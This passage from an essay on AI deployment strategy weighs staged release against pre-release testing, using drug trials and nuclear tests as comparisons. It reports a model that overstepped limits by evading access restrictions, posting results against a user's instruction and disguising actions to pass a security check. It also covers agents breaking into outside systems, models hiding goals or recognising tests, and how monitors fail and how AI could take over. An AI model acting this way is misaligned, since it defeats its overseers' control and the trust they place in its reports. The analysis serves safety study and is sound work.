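Deployment can also reduce the time a company has to use what it learns, even if it learns a lot. Mowshowitz points out that the release of ChatGPT greatly increased spending on language models across the industry, an effect that had little to do with whether progress was gradual. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a slower transition would be easier to make safe, and that developers might need to coordinate to slow down at critical points.

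Supporters can fairly reply that every alternative also depends on premises. People who want to establish safety before deployment have to think of the right dangers to test for, and Wildavsky argued that they often won't. Small releases might also show which of the five premises are failing. If each new model surprised its developers more than the last, they would have a reason to take smaller steps or to stop.

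### A long-running model at OpenAI

The best worked example so far is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI had trained a general-purpose model to work on a problem by itself for very long periods, and had used it to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of people inside the company then began using the model for other work, while OpenAI monitored what it did.

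The model was persistent in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one case, a user had told it to share its results only inside the company, while the task instructions said to post them publicly. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on outside access, then posted the results. Another time, it disguised its actions to get past a security check. Many of its individual steps looked acceptable, so controls that examined one action at a time could miss what the sequence was leading to.

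OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember helped them follow the instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until a user reviews it. To check the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

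In this case, limited deployment worked as its supporters say it does. The tests had covered shorter tasks, and real use revealed a problem that appeared over longer ones. OpenAI learned this while few people had access, and stopped without waiting for a disaster.

The evidence is limited, though, because OpenAI described its own model, chose which cases to publish and judged for itself how serious the remaining failures were. It didn't say how many situations it reran or what share of the misbehaviour the monitor caught. It also acknowledged that the model might not attempt the same thing on a second run, so a rerun without misbehaviour doesn't always mean that the safeguards worked. Only days before OpenAI published its account, agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

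Every failure in the account was also recoverable. The public post came closest to being an exception. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest credited the method it described. This did no obvious harm, since the method was a better way to train a small language model. If the post had contained something dangerous, closing it just as quickly would not have undone the disclosure. OpenAI could correct the model because publishing that particular information didn't matter much, but OpenAI hadn't arranged in advance for the information to be harmless.

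### How drug trials limit exposure

Medicine has long used a form of limited deployment. Researchers usually test a new drug on animals, then on a few volunteers at a low dose, and only later on larger groups. Each stage is supposed to reveal problems before more people take the drug.

In March 2006, doctors at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, gave six healthy men the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero had designed to activate T cells, a type of immune cell. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as large. Within about 90 minutes, all six men were ill. Their immune systems had released large amounts of signalling proteins, and several of their organs began to fail. They survived after intensive care, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. Two other men, who had received a placebo, were unharmed.

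The animal tests missed the danger because of a small difference between species. The antibody acts on a molecule called CD28, which humans have on a kind of memory T cell that can produce a violent reaction. The monkeys' equivalent cells lack it. Laboratory tests on human blood cells had also missed the danger. After the trial, British government scientists tested the cells with the antibody fixed to a surface instead of loose in liquid, and the cells reacted strongly. Like OpenAI, they had learned from a failure how to design a test that would have caught it.

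All six men were harmed because the doctors started a new infusion roughly every ten minutes, while the reaction took an hour or more to become obvious. The number of people exposed before anyone notices a problem is roughly the rate of exposure multiplied by the delay, so an hour's delay was enough to expose all six. If the doctors had treated one man a day, the same reaction would have injured only one. The trial was small, but the doctors left no time to learn from the first man before treating the others.

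An expert group set up by the British government recommended leaving a proper interval between dosing the first volunteers. It also wanted researchers to consider the lowest dose likely to have any effect in humans when choosing a starting dose, instead of relying on what animals could tolerate. By later estimates, the London dose would have occupied about 90% of the CD28 molecules it targeted, so it was low only compared with the monkeys' dose. European regulators adopted similar guidance in 2007. A Russian company later tested the same antibody in volunteers, starting at about a thousandth of the London dose, and didn't see the same reaction.

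The new rules didn't prevent every such accident. In 2016 a man died after taking part in an early trial of a different drug in Rennes, France. After he went to hospital one evening, the staff could have taken his illness as a warning and withheld the next dose from the other volunteers in his group, but they gave it the following morning. Regulators later revised the guidance again.

AI developers can copy much of this. They can give a model to a few users first, wait long enough for slow problems to appear, and increase its access to tools and networks in small steps. But a drug can normally harm only the person who takes it, so limiting the number of volunteers limits the damage. The damage an AI system does may depend very little on how many people use it. If a model could escape human control, one copy in one laboratory might be enough for that to happen. For a failure like that, developers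 would have to limit what the system can do and reach, rather than how many people use it.

Consent is another difference. The men in London were paid volunteers who had agreed to take an experimental drug, and a regulator had approved the trial. Nolan quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, who called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". That is a harsh description of a small internal trial like the one in 2026, but it fits public releases better, where mistakes can harm people who never chose to use the system. Short complained that Wildavsky, too, gave little attention to who suffers from other people's errors.

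### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-2, a language model the company announced in February 2019, was about how much evidence a developer should need before it slows down. OpenAI feared misuse, so it released a partial version first and the full model months later. Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and others suspected a publicity stunt.

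No disaster followed GPT-2's release. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI attributed its earlier caution to the old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Brundage, who had helped plan the release, disagreed, saying that none of the caution had depended on that belief. He considered GPT-2 an early example of iterative deployment because OpenAI had released it in steps and shared what it learned at each one. The published sequence of releases supports him on this, whatever people at the company believed about AGI at the time.

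OpenAI didn't know in 2019 whether GPT-2 would be harmful, and it released the model gradually to find out. The harmless outcome doesn't make that caution a mistake. If it did, every safe release would be a reason to be less careful with the next. Brundage called OpenAI's apparent demand for overwhelming evidence "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

Wildavsky would have warned against the opposite standard, which requires a developer to prove that a new technology will never do harm. Nobody can prove that, so the developer would never release anything. Between the two standards, a company could ask for little evidence before a small, reversible step, and for much more before giving a model wide access to other computers or publishing it for anyone to download. Those larger steps are hard to reverse, even if the model has behaved well so far.

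Mowshowitz argues that iterative deployment is a good policy only if developers also use it to work out when to stop. They could decide beforehand which observations would make them pause, as drug trial staff can, because it is harder to judge a warning objectively once a launch date depends on the answer. In 2026 OpenAI paused its long-running model over behaviour that was troubling but far from catastrophic. That was a lower threshold for pausing than Brundage had feared, although only some of OpenAI's own staff were using the model.

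## The case that experience ends before the failure that matters

OpenAI could correct its long-running model because the model's failures left people able to do so. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the worst dangers leave no chance for correction. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He observed that people's habits for dealing with danger come from disasters that have happened many times, such as epidemics, wars and industrial accidents, and that nobody has had that kind of practice with extinction. He therefore rejected what he called the reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. He wanted people to foresee new threats and act against them early, even if that required large sacrifices.

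In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) added that people must get their precautions "sufficiently right the first time", and doubted that many institutions could. He also warned that governments that tried and failed might use a speculative danger to excuse military aggression, oppressive security agencies or needless limits on civil liberties, which could increase the total risk. Wildavsky would have agreed with much of this.

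Bostrom's claim about trial and error is partly true by definition, but people might still learn enough beforehand to prevent the disaster. His earliest example of a man-made existential risk is the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb project's scientists, ordered a study of this risk before the test, and scientists now know that the disaster was physically impossible. Anyone who thinks experience with AI won't teach us enough in time has to explain why smaller failures and prior study won't be enough in this case.

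### Yudkowsky's first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky offered an explanation in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue goals that people would want it to have. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. At some point, developers will run an AI system that could kill everyone, for example by designing a weapon, manipulating people or building something smarter than itself.
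2. If that system is badly aligned, it will kill everyone, and nobody will get another try.
3. Developers therefore can't align it by letting it make lethal mistakes and correcting them. They have to train and test it while failure is still survivable.
4. Whatever makes a system safe in those conditions has to keep working in dangerous ones, which are very different.
5. Developers can't escape the problem by building only weak systems, because somebody else will eventually build a strong one.

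Yudkowsky calls the first time anyone runs such a system the "first critical try". He accepts that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but he expects much of it to no longer hold after the change described in step four.

A more capable system has more options, both in what it can do and in how it can think, so some problems may never appear in weaker systems, and others may come back after a fix that seemed to work. Yudkowsky expects one of these problems to be deliberate deception of the developers. Without better information, he guesses that it comes about halfway along the order in which problems naturally appear. About half of the problems would then first appear in systems that had already begun to deceive people, when observation would be least reliable.

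Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks this would help only if they foresaw all the dangerous problems, managed to produce them, and found solutions that still worked when the real problems arose.

Yudkowsky's main precedent is human evolution, which he calls the only known case in which an outside process of improvement produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and for a long time human behaviour served that end fairly well. Then, in a short burst of new technology, people invented contraception. By Hume's standard, one case can teach something if people understand it well, but engineers differ from natural selection in ways that could matter, since they can look for the change they fear and can stop.

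Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited safe retries, as they have solved many other problems. Most neural networks used a fragile mathematical function called the sigmoid for decades before researchers discovered and popularised a much simpler one that works far better. The simpler function, max(*x*, 0), leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Yudkowsky expects the first critical try to come while alignment still relies on similarly fragile methods, before researchers have found the simpler ones that work better.

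Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), divide the history of AI into two periods, Before and After. In the first, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. In the second, it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". A reader quotes this definition in a comment on Boaz Barak's post *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*.

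The book's online supplement illustrates the gap with someone who is thinking of making a co-worker called Bob dictator of the country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he'd do with an army. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradual progress doesn't solve this, because however slowly Bob's power grows, at some point nobody can remove him, and nobody has tested him in that position.

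### How the cycle can break unnoticed

Deception and sudden jumps in ability are the best-known reasons to expect trial and error to fail. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes more ordinary problems that can make it fail, some of which already affect companies and governments.

Attempts to fix problems can hide them instead. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some faults, but they also write software that fails silently, so the dashboard improves while the product gets worse. He thinks something similar happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to earn higher ratings from people. The method corrects faults that raters notice but rewards those they regularly overlook. This can happen even when the model is too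 weak to plan a deception.

One objection is that organisations have always hidden problems and humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that twentieth-century organisations weren't powerful enough to kill everyone. That explains why humanity survived past hidden problems, but it doesn't show that problems hidden in AI systems will be lethal.

Sometimes nobody knows what to look for. Suppose an AI model designs a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. It works as promised, and the plans spread around the world before anyone asks whether the generator could be turned into a bomb. Tests of how well it generates power would not have revealed the danger, however many were run.

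Asking an expert helps only if people can tell good advice from bad. In another of Wentworth's examples, a medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, charcoal and sulphur. One adviser says the powder will explode, and another says the mixing is a ceremony that lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them, and the direct way to find out is to mix the powder himself and risk an explosion.

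Feedback can also come too late. A short laboratory test would have confirmed that leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly. But lead also made people less intelligent and more aggressive, and this took years to show. A test long enough to reveal the harm would have had to expose a large population for decades, roughly as the sale of leaded petrol did. The example is a little weaker than Wentworth suggests, because people had known for centuries that lead was poisonous and so had a reason to worry before the results came in. Countries could also stop using leaded petrol once they understood the damage, though they couldn't undo the harm to people who had grown up breathing it.

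Finally, trial and error improves whatever people measure, which may not be what they want. Wentworth takes this point from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. A police force can learn by experiment how to reduce the number of reported crimes, but some of the methods that work will do so by discouraging people from reporting crimes. If AI systems become very good at improving such figures, people could gradually lose control of their institutions while the figures looked excellent, perhaps without any single disaster for an incident database to record.

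Wentworth concludes that safety researchers should focus on the cases where trial and error fails, since humanity will probably survive the others anyway. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show how often trial and error fails.

### Why a waiting system would have a clean record

An AI system that was hiding its goals would be harder to catch than any of these. Suppose its goals conflict with those of its developers, and it can predict how they'd react if they found out. While it is weak, open disobedience would lead them to retrain it or shut it down, so it would do the same helpful work as a system that shared their goals, until it had a good chance of taking over.

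Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks a new model has an 80% chance of being harmless, a 10% chance of having bad goals and being careless, and a 10% chance of having bad goals and being patient. A careless model would visibly misbehave about once in every thousand opportunities. The model then gets through 5,000 opportunities without misbehaving. A careless model would have less than a 1% chance of doing that, so carelessness is almost ruled out. The chance that the model is harmless rises to about 89%, and the chance that it is patient rises to about 11%. A million more clean trials would hardly change either number, because harmless and patient models would both pass them all.

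However, the record isn't evidence that the model is deceptive. At the start, the model was eight times as likely to be harmless as to be hostile and waiting, and it still is. Even a million good answers don't prove that it isn't hostile. Either conclusion needs another kind of evidence, such as knowledge of how the model works inside.

Hume's Indian prince, who refused to believe accounts of frost, had an easier problem. He could have sent someone to a cold country to check and trusted the result, because water behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. Some AI models already recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may not show how they will behave in deployment.

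A commenter in the discussion of Barak's post described a case where ability grows smoothly but behaviour changes all at once. Suppose an AI system's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try once it believes the chance has reached 23%. Its behaviour looks perfect for 22 days. A very cautious company might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it tries on day 18 instead. The company then faces an actual 18% chance of losing everything. If the attempt fails, the company has caught the system and can study it, but still has to find a change that would hold on day 23 and afterwards.

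### When people get things right the first time

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) pointed out that any action based on an assumption is a critical try with respect to that assumption if the action would be disastrous were the assumption false. Someone who sips from a bottle of water is assuming it doesn't contain a deadly poison, and won't learn anything from being wrong. Hardly anyone worries about this, because the assumption is almost certainly true.

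Carlsmith also imagines a small scientific experiment near a supervolcano. If it set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody could learn from the mistake, but the evidence suggests that the experiment is extremely unlikely to cause one. Irreversibility makes a failure worse but not more likely, so people who expect an AI catastrophe need a separate reason to think that failure is likely.

However, the water drinker can rely on experience with billions of bottles, while an experimenter with a new technology may have only an analysis. Bostrom points out that the analysis could be wrong. If it puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains an error and the true figure is one in a hundred, the overall chance of disaster is about one in 100,000, nearly all of it due to the possible error.

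People sometimes succeed at hard things on the first try. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, and he thinks people generally manage this by working in similar conditions with lower stakes until they are confident enough. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander close to the Moon's surface and back. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that engineers can succeed on the first try, as with space probes, but they say it takes a solid understanding of the system, which AI researchers don't have.

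Success may also require no special skill. Developers may be unsure whether their training methods produce models that fake good behaviour, when in fact the methods never do. Going ahead would then have been safe but still reckless, like crossing a road blindfolded when no car happens to be coming.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Some critical tries might be avoidable. Carlsmith ties critical tries to a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. Once AI systems have this advantage, people can no longer rely on the systems being unable to do this and have to rely on them choosing not to. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage by how many AI agents would have to act and whether they would have to act together.

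| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | Could people prevent AI from ever having it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries, without help from other agents | Possibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents are able to plan together, and do | Harder, though people could limit how agents communicate and depend less on them for defence |
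| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power within a short time, without planning together | Hardest, because cutting off communication isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Several agents seek power over a longer time, without planning together | Easier than over a short time, because people can notice and correct each attempt |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI agent can ever take over the world. They might do this by spreading power widely and constantly improving their defences, but preventing a takeover would be difficult if one agent could copy or improve itself very quickly.

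Defending against a single powerful agent can create another danger, however. Stopping a superintelligent hacker might require superintelligent defenders, and those defenders might be able to take over if they joined forces with the hacker. Carlsmith suggests relying more on tools that aren't agents and on technology that humans can check. He still thinks that if development continues unabated, some group of AI agents will probably become able to take over by working together.

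Agents could also act at about the same time without agreeing to. A war or natural disaster might give many of them a better chance of success at once. One agent's visible attempt might also prompt others to act, if they expected to share in its success or to lose their own chance once humans reacted. If the attempts came six months apart, people might deal with one agent before another acted.

This gives supporters of limited deployment a partial answer to Bostrom. If people can keep every AI agent from having a decisive advantage, each agent's failures stay recoverable, and trial and error can continue. But this relies on a different assumption, that the agents can't take over, and being wrong about that could be just as fatal. Someone replying to Carlsmith's essay added that humans could lose control without AI gaining any such advantage, if they started a process that went badly and never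 stopped it, even though they could.

### Learning before the critical try

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that people have to align the first really dangerous system correctly with the claim that they can't learn how from earlier experiments and failures. He agrees with the first claim, but he expects researchers to learn a great deal beforehand, for instance by building small models that show particular kinds of misalignment.

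He worries more that nothing forces anyone to do this work. A bridge that falls down has to be redesigned before anyone can use it, but a developer can ignore a troubling experiment and build a stronger model anyway. He therefore thinks that having one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

The charge of confusion is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that people can learn from weaker systems. The two men mainly disagree about how useful those lessons will be. They might both be right about different parts of the problem, if researchers could in principle learn enough in time but won't without an enormous effort that nobody is making.

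Barak goes further than Christiano and doubts that there will be one decisive moment. He expects a long series of models, each trusted with somewhat longer and more important work than the last. In the dictator example, Bob would be an intern, then a manager, and perhaps the real mayor of a town before anyone put him in charge of a country. For the feared scenario to happen, every version of Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly before it could do anything else perfectly, which Barak finds very unlikely. If alignment fails, he expects people to see failures that grow over time. They might explain these away and end in disaster, but only after missing many chances to prevent it.

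This is a good objection to the idea that there will be no warning signs until the end. Agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 don't hide everything. But Barak's opponents reply that the systems people catch are the careless ones. If developers train a model until it stops misbehaving where they can see it, they may have removed the bad goals or only the carelessness. Another researcher in the discussion expects the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall towards zero in either case, and expects the decline to look like progress.

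Researchers may also get only a few attempts. One participant who disagreed with Barak expected researchers to be able to study AI systems that conceal their goals, but thought this could easily go badly. Powerful models are expensive, so there may be only a few different ones to study, and if AI speeds up AI research there may be little time. Suppose that systems above a certain level of ability can hide their goals reliably, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study the weaker systems that fail to hide their goals, but would have to hope that the lessons held across the whole range above them. A company that trained a new leading model every six months for two years would get four attempts. Samsung needed more than one attempt to correct a phone battery, and AI systems could be harder to correct because they may deliberately hide their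 flaws from inspectors.

Developers who align one system capable of takeover may build a stronger one the next year, and they need to succeed again each time. If every new system had an independent 5% chance of causing an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one such failure in ten systems would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Developers would learn between attempts, so later systems might well be safer, but earlier successes wouldn't make up for one irreversible failure.

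### Whether lessons transfer

Most people in this dispute could accept that an irreversible failure leaves no second chance, and that researchers can learn from weaker systems. Carlsmith separates both points from the claim that people can't learn enough in similar conditions with lower stakes. The argument depends on this last claim, because even years of careful deployment could leave developers unprepared if lessons from safe conditions transfer badly. If those lessons transfer well, a critical AI try could be more like the Moon landing.

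Yudkowsky and Soares show that the conditions will be different, since no test can give an AI system a real chance to take over without risking an actual takeover. But lessons from earlier experience can still hold under different conditions. As one of their critics observed, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. How well the lessons transfer depends partly on what goals training produces, because a chance to take over would matter a great deal to a system that had behaved well only until it got one, and might not matter at all to a system that doesn't seek power. People are still trying to find out which goals training produces.

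Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by using simulations, where an AI system could attempt a takeover many times without harming anyone. They would use the simulations to find a general alignment method, then apply it to real-world systems. The plan would work only if the AI systems didn't realise they were in a simulation and the developers applied the method correctly outside it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection to laboratory tests that imitate an opportunity to take over. Researchers would need a theory of how the system thinks to know whether the imitation was close enough, and nobody could fully test that theory until the opportunity was real.

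People can still test part of the premise. Barak suggests studying which alignment methods keep working as models get stronger. Researchers could record how well they expect a method to work on the next model, then check. Repeated surprises would support Yudkowsky, and a long run of accurate predictions would give Barak some support, though less if the models had learned to recognise the tests.

None of this justifies the near-certainty of disaster that Yudkowsky expresses in *AGI Ruin*. He would need to show that alignment is very unlikely to survive the change to dangerous conditions, and one evolutionary precedent and a list of ways it could fail don't show that. A Lawfare review similarly criticizes the book for leaving questions open, including how difficult alignment is and what happens before the first superhuman system. But a developer who treated those open questions as a reason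 to go ahead would commit the safe uncertainty fallacy, since nobody has shown that the lessons will transfer either.

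## The case for testing and argument before deployment

Developers who don't know whether earlier lessons will transfer still have to decide whether to run the next system. They can test it first in conditions where a failure does little harm, and they can work out from theory what it might do elsewhere. Physicists in the 1940s relied mostly on theory to judge whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. AI developers have no comparable theory of the models they train, so they rely mostly on tests.

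### What different tests can establish

To measure what a model can do, testers might ask it to break into a set of practice computers, or have biologists check how much it could help someone make a weapon. Success shows that the model has the ability, but after a failure somebody else might still get more out of it with better instructions, extra software tools or further training. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers allow for this with a margin. In their example, the developer adds a year's expected improvement in tools and instructions, plus the effect of further training that uses over a tenth of the original computing power. The developer has to assess the model again once anyone improves it by more than the margin, but setting the margin requires a forecast of what other people will discover.

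Other tests put a model in a simulated situation, such as a company's network, and record what it does. The results are good evidence about that situation. To apply them to real use, testers have to assume that the simulation matches real use in the respects that affect the model's behaviour, and they may not know what those are. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes a simulated robot that people trained to grasp an object by giving it feedback. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping. In another example, a program seemed remarkably good at classifying images, but the images came from two databases, one slower than the other, and the program was timing how long each image took to arrive. Testing it on images from only one database would have exposed this, but testers would first have had to suspect the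 problem.

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model fail, for instance by disguising a harmful request as a harmless one. A single success proves that the failure is possible and gives the developer something to repair. If no attempt succeeds, the developer can infer that the model is safe only by assuming that the testers were about as inventive as its future users. Suppose one user in 100,000 would find a way past the safeguards. A team of fifty testers, if they were like ordinary users, would have about a 0.05% chance of including such a person. Ten million users would include about a hundred. Professional testers are much better at this than ordinary users, but they would have to make up for being outnumbered 200,000 to one.

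All these tests also depend on people using the same model that the testers examined. This is roughly true at present because developers freeze a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before they test and release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), imagines a coding assistant that keeps learning from its users instead. Many users who object to its refusals have good reasons, so it gradually learns to refuse less. Six months later, the test report no longer describes the model in use. The developer could test again whenever the model had changed by more than a set amount, but the model might then learn from the tests how to pass them. The Initiative doesn't expect leading models to learn this way very soon.

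### What tests found in two recent models

Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity were off during these tests, so the figures show what might happen if the filters failed or somebody removed them, not how often the released product would behave like this. They also show that the newer model was more inclined to go beyond its instructions in this setting. This is useful to know before release, but the public learned of it on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began the rollout.

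Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Supporters of testing can fairly count this as a success, because OpenAI acted before any member of the public had used the model.

The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI's tests would catch every dangerous model. Even a crude test can justify stopping if the result is bad, but a good result justifies going ahead only if the test would probably have revealed a problem. OpenAI's earlier tests covered only shorter tasks, so they had missed the evasions by its long-running model.

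### When a model recognises the test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. Something similar can happen without any intelligence. Korzekwa describes an experiment in which the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He moved each mutant to a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked at first, but then copying rates began to rise again. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and because he removed only the fast copiers he could detect, the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

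In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models to reason about rules against covert misbehaviour. Feakins and colleagues report that this reduced the models' measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that models misbehaved less when they thought they were in one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

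To see how large this effect could be, suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises one test in ten, testers will measure a rate of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2%, or 9.2%. If the next version has the same two rates but recognises six tests in ten, the measured rate will fall to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2%, or 5.2%. That is nearly half the earlier figure, even though the model breaks the rule just as often in real use.

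Testers can make tests more like real work and count how often a model mentions being tested, but a model might recognise a test without saying so. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests looking inside the model as well. It compares current tests to a driving test, in which an examiner watches the car for an hour. If researchers knew which internal mechanisms made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those directly, as a mechanic checks that the brakes are connected. The Initiative says that tools for tracking these mechanisms as a model changes don't exist yet.

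### Why the atmosphere would not burn

Theory can cover situations that would be too dangerous to test, if it includes everything that matters in them. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, relied on theory to rule out the possibility that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere before their first test in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and a third physicist wrote up the argument in August 1946, probably in a form similar to the wartime reasoning.

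Air is mostly nitrogen. At a high enough temperature, some nitrogen nuclei will collide hard enough to react and release energy, which heats the air around them. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region has to produce energy faster than it loses it, so the physicists could answer the question by comparing these two rates. The main loss is radiation from fast-moving electrons, and most of this radiation escapes because air is so transparent.

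The physicists could calculate quite well how much energy the air would lose, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei would react about as often as their size allowed, a value roughly sixteen times the highest that anyone had measured for nitrogen's reactions with some smaller particles. They also assumed that every reaction would release as much energy as possible. Even with these assumptions, the energy losses were greater than the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". The margin shrank at extremely high temperatures, but producing these would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and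 on that scale the air would lose energy in a further way that stopped the reaction.

Physicists could not have used Hume's method of counting past cases to judge whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because there were no past cases. But they had plenty of experience with nuclei, electrons and radiation, and their conclusion that the atmosphere would not ignite held even when they assumed the worst about the quantities they didn't know exactly.

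They admitted that the argument was incomplete. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* highlights their caveats that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, that the argument had no satisfactory experimental basis and that more work was highly desirable. The physicist Percy Bridgman raised a similar worry in 1946, before the United States exploded a bomb under water. He thought even the best minds lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen so far into new territory.

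The calculation also didn't give a probability of catastrophe. Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* expresses doubt that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. The 1946 argument supports this doubt because it compares energy gains with losses, which doesn't yield a probability.

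In 1979 two scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked what it would take to set a planet on fire. They found that a bomb of 20 million megatons would ignite the oceans if the water contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it does now. This is more reassuring than a statement that disaster is unlikely, because it shows how far the real world is from the dangerous conditions. Nobody can yet say how far a particular AI model is from being able to escape human control, or even how to measure that distance.

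### What the designers of Castle Bravo left out

Los Alamos also designed the hydrogen bomb that the United States detonated at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Castle* gives the designers' best estimate of the yield as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, to do almost nothing. But fast neutrons from the explosion also broke up the lithium-7, producing much more tritium. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives this explanation, although according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the US government still keeps secret exactly how the scientists went wrong.

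Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands before the authorities evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen. The fallout also covered 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September. Their boat had been outside the official danger zone, which the Navy had drawn up to keep spies away, without considering health. Even the people running the test, who had expected their control bunker to be upwind, had to shelter in its most heavily protected room for 11 hours.

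Both calculations relied on nuclear physics and came from the same laboratory. For the atmosphere, the physicists assumed the unknown reaction rate was about as high as it could be. For the bomb, the designers wrongly treated one reaction as negligible. Their range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed for uncertainty about the reactions they had included, but not about the one they had left out. Deliberately overestimating a danger is a good habit when something has to be right the first time, but it only works for dangers people have thought of.

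The scientists quickly corrected the mistake from experience. After Bravo, they raised their estimates for the other bombs in the series and widened the ranges. For the next one, Romeo, they changed the predicted range from 1.5–7 megatons to 1.5–15, and the yield was 11. Of the five tests after Bravo, four had yields within the new ranges and one was a dud. Only one of the four bombs with earlier predictions had a yield within its original range. The scientists could learn this way because Bravo, though it contaminated islands and killed a man, left them able to run more tests.

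### How far to trust a very small number

Bravo went wrong because the designers' model of the explosion was wrong, which is a possibility that a risk estimate can't fully include. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a scientist who calculates the chance of a disaster has really calculated the chance if the argument is sound. The overall chance is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

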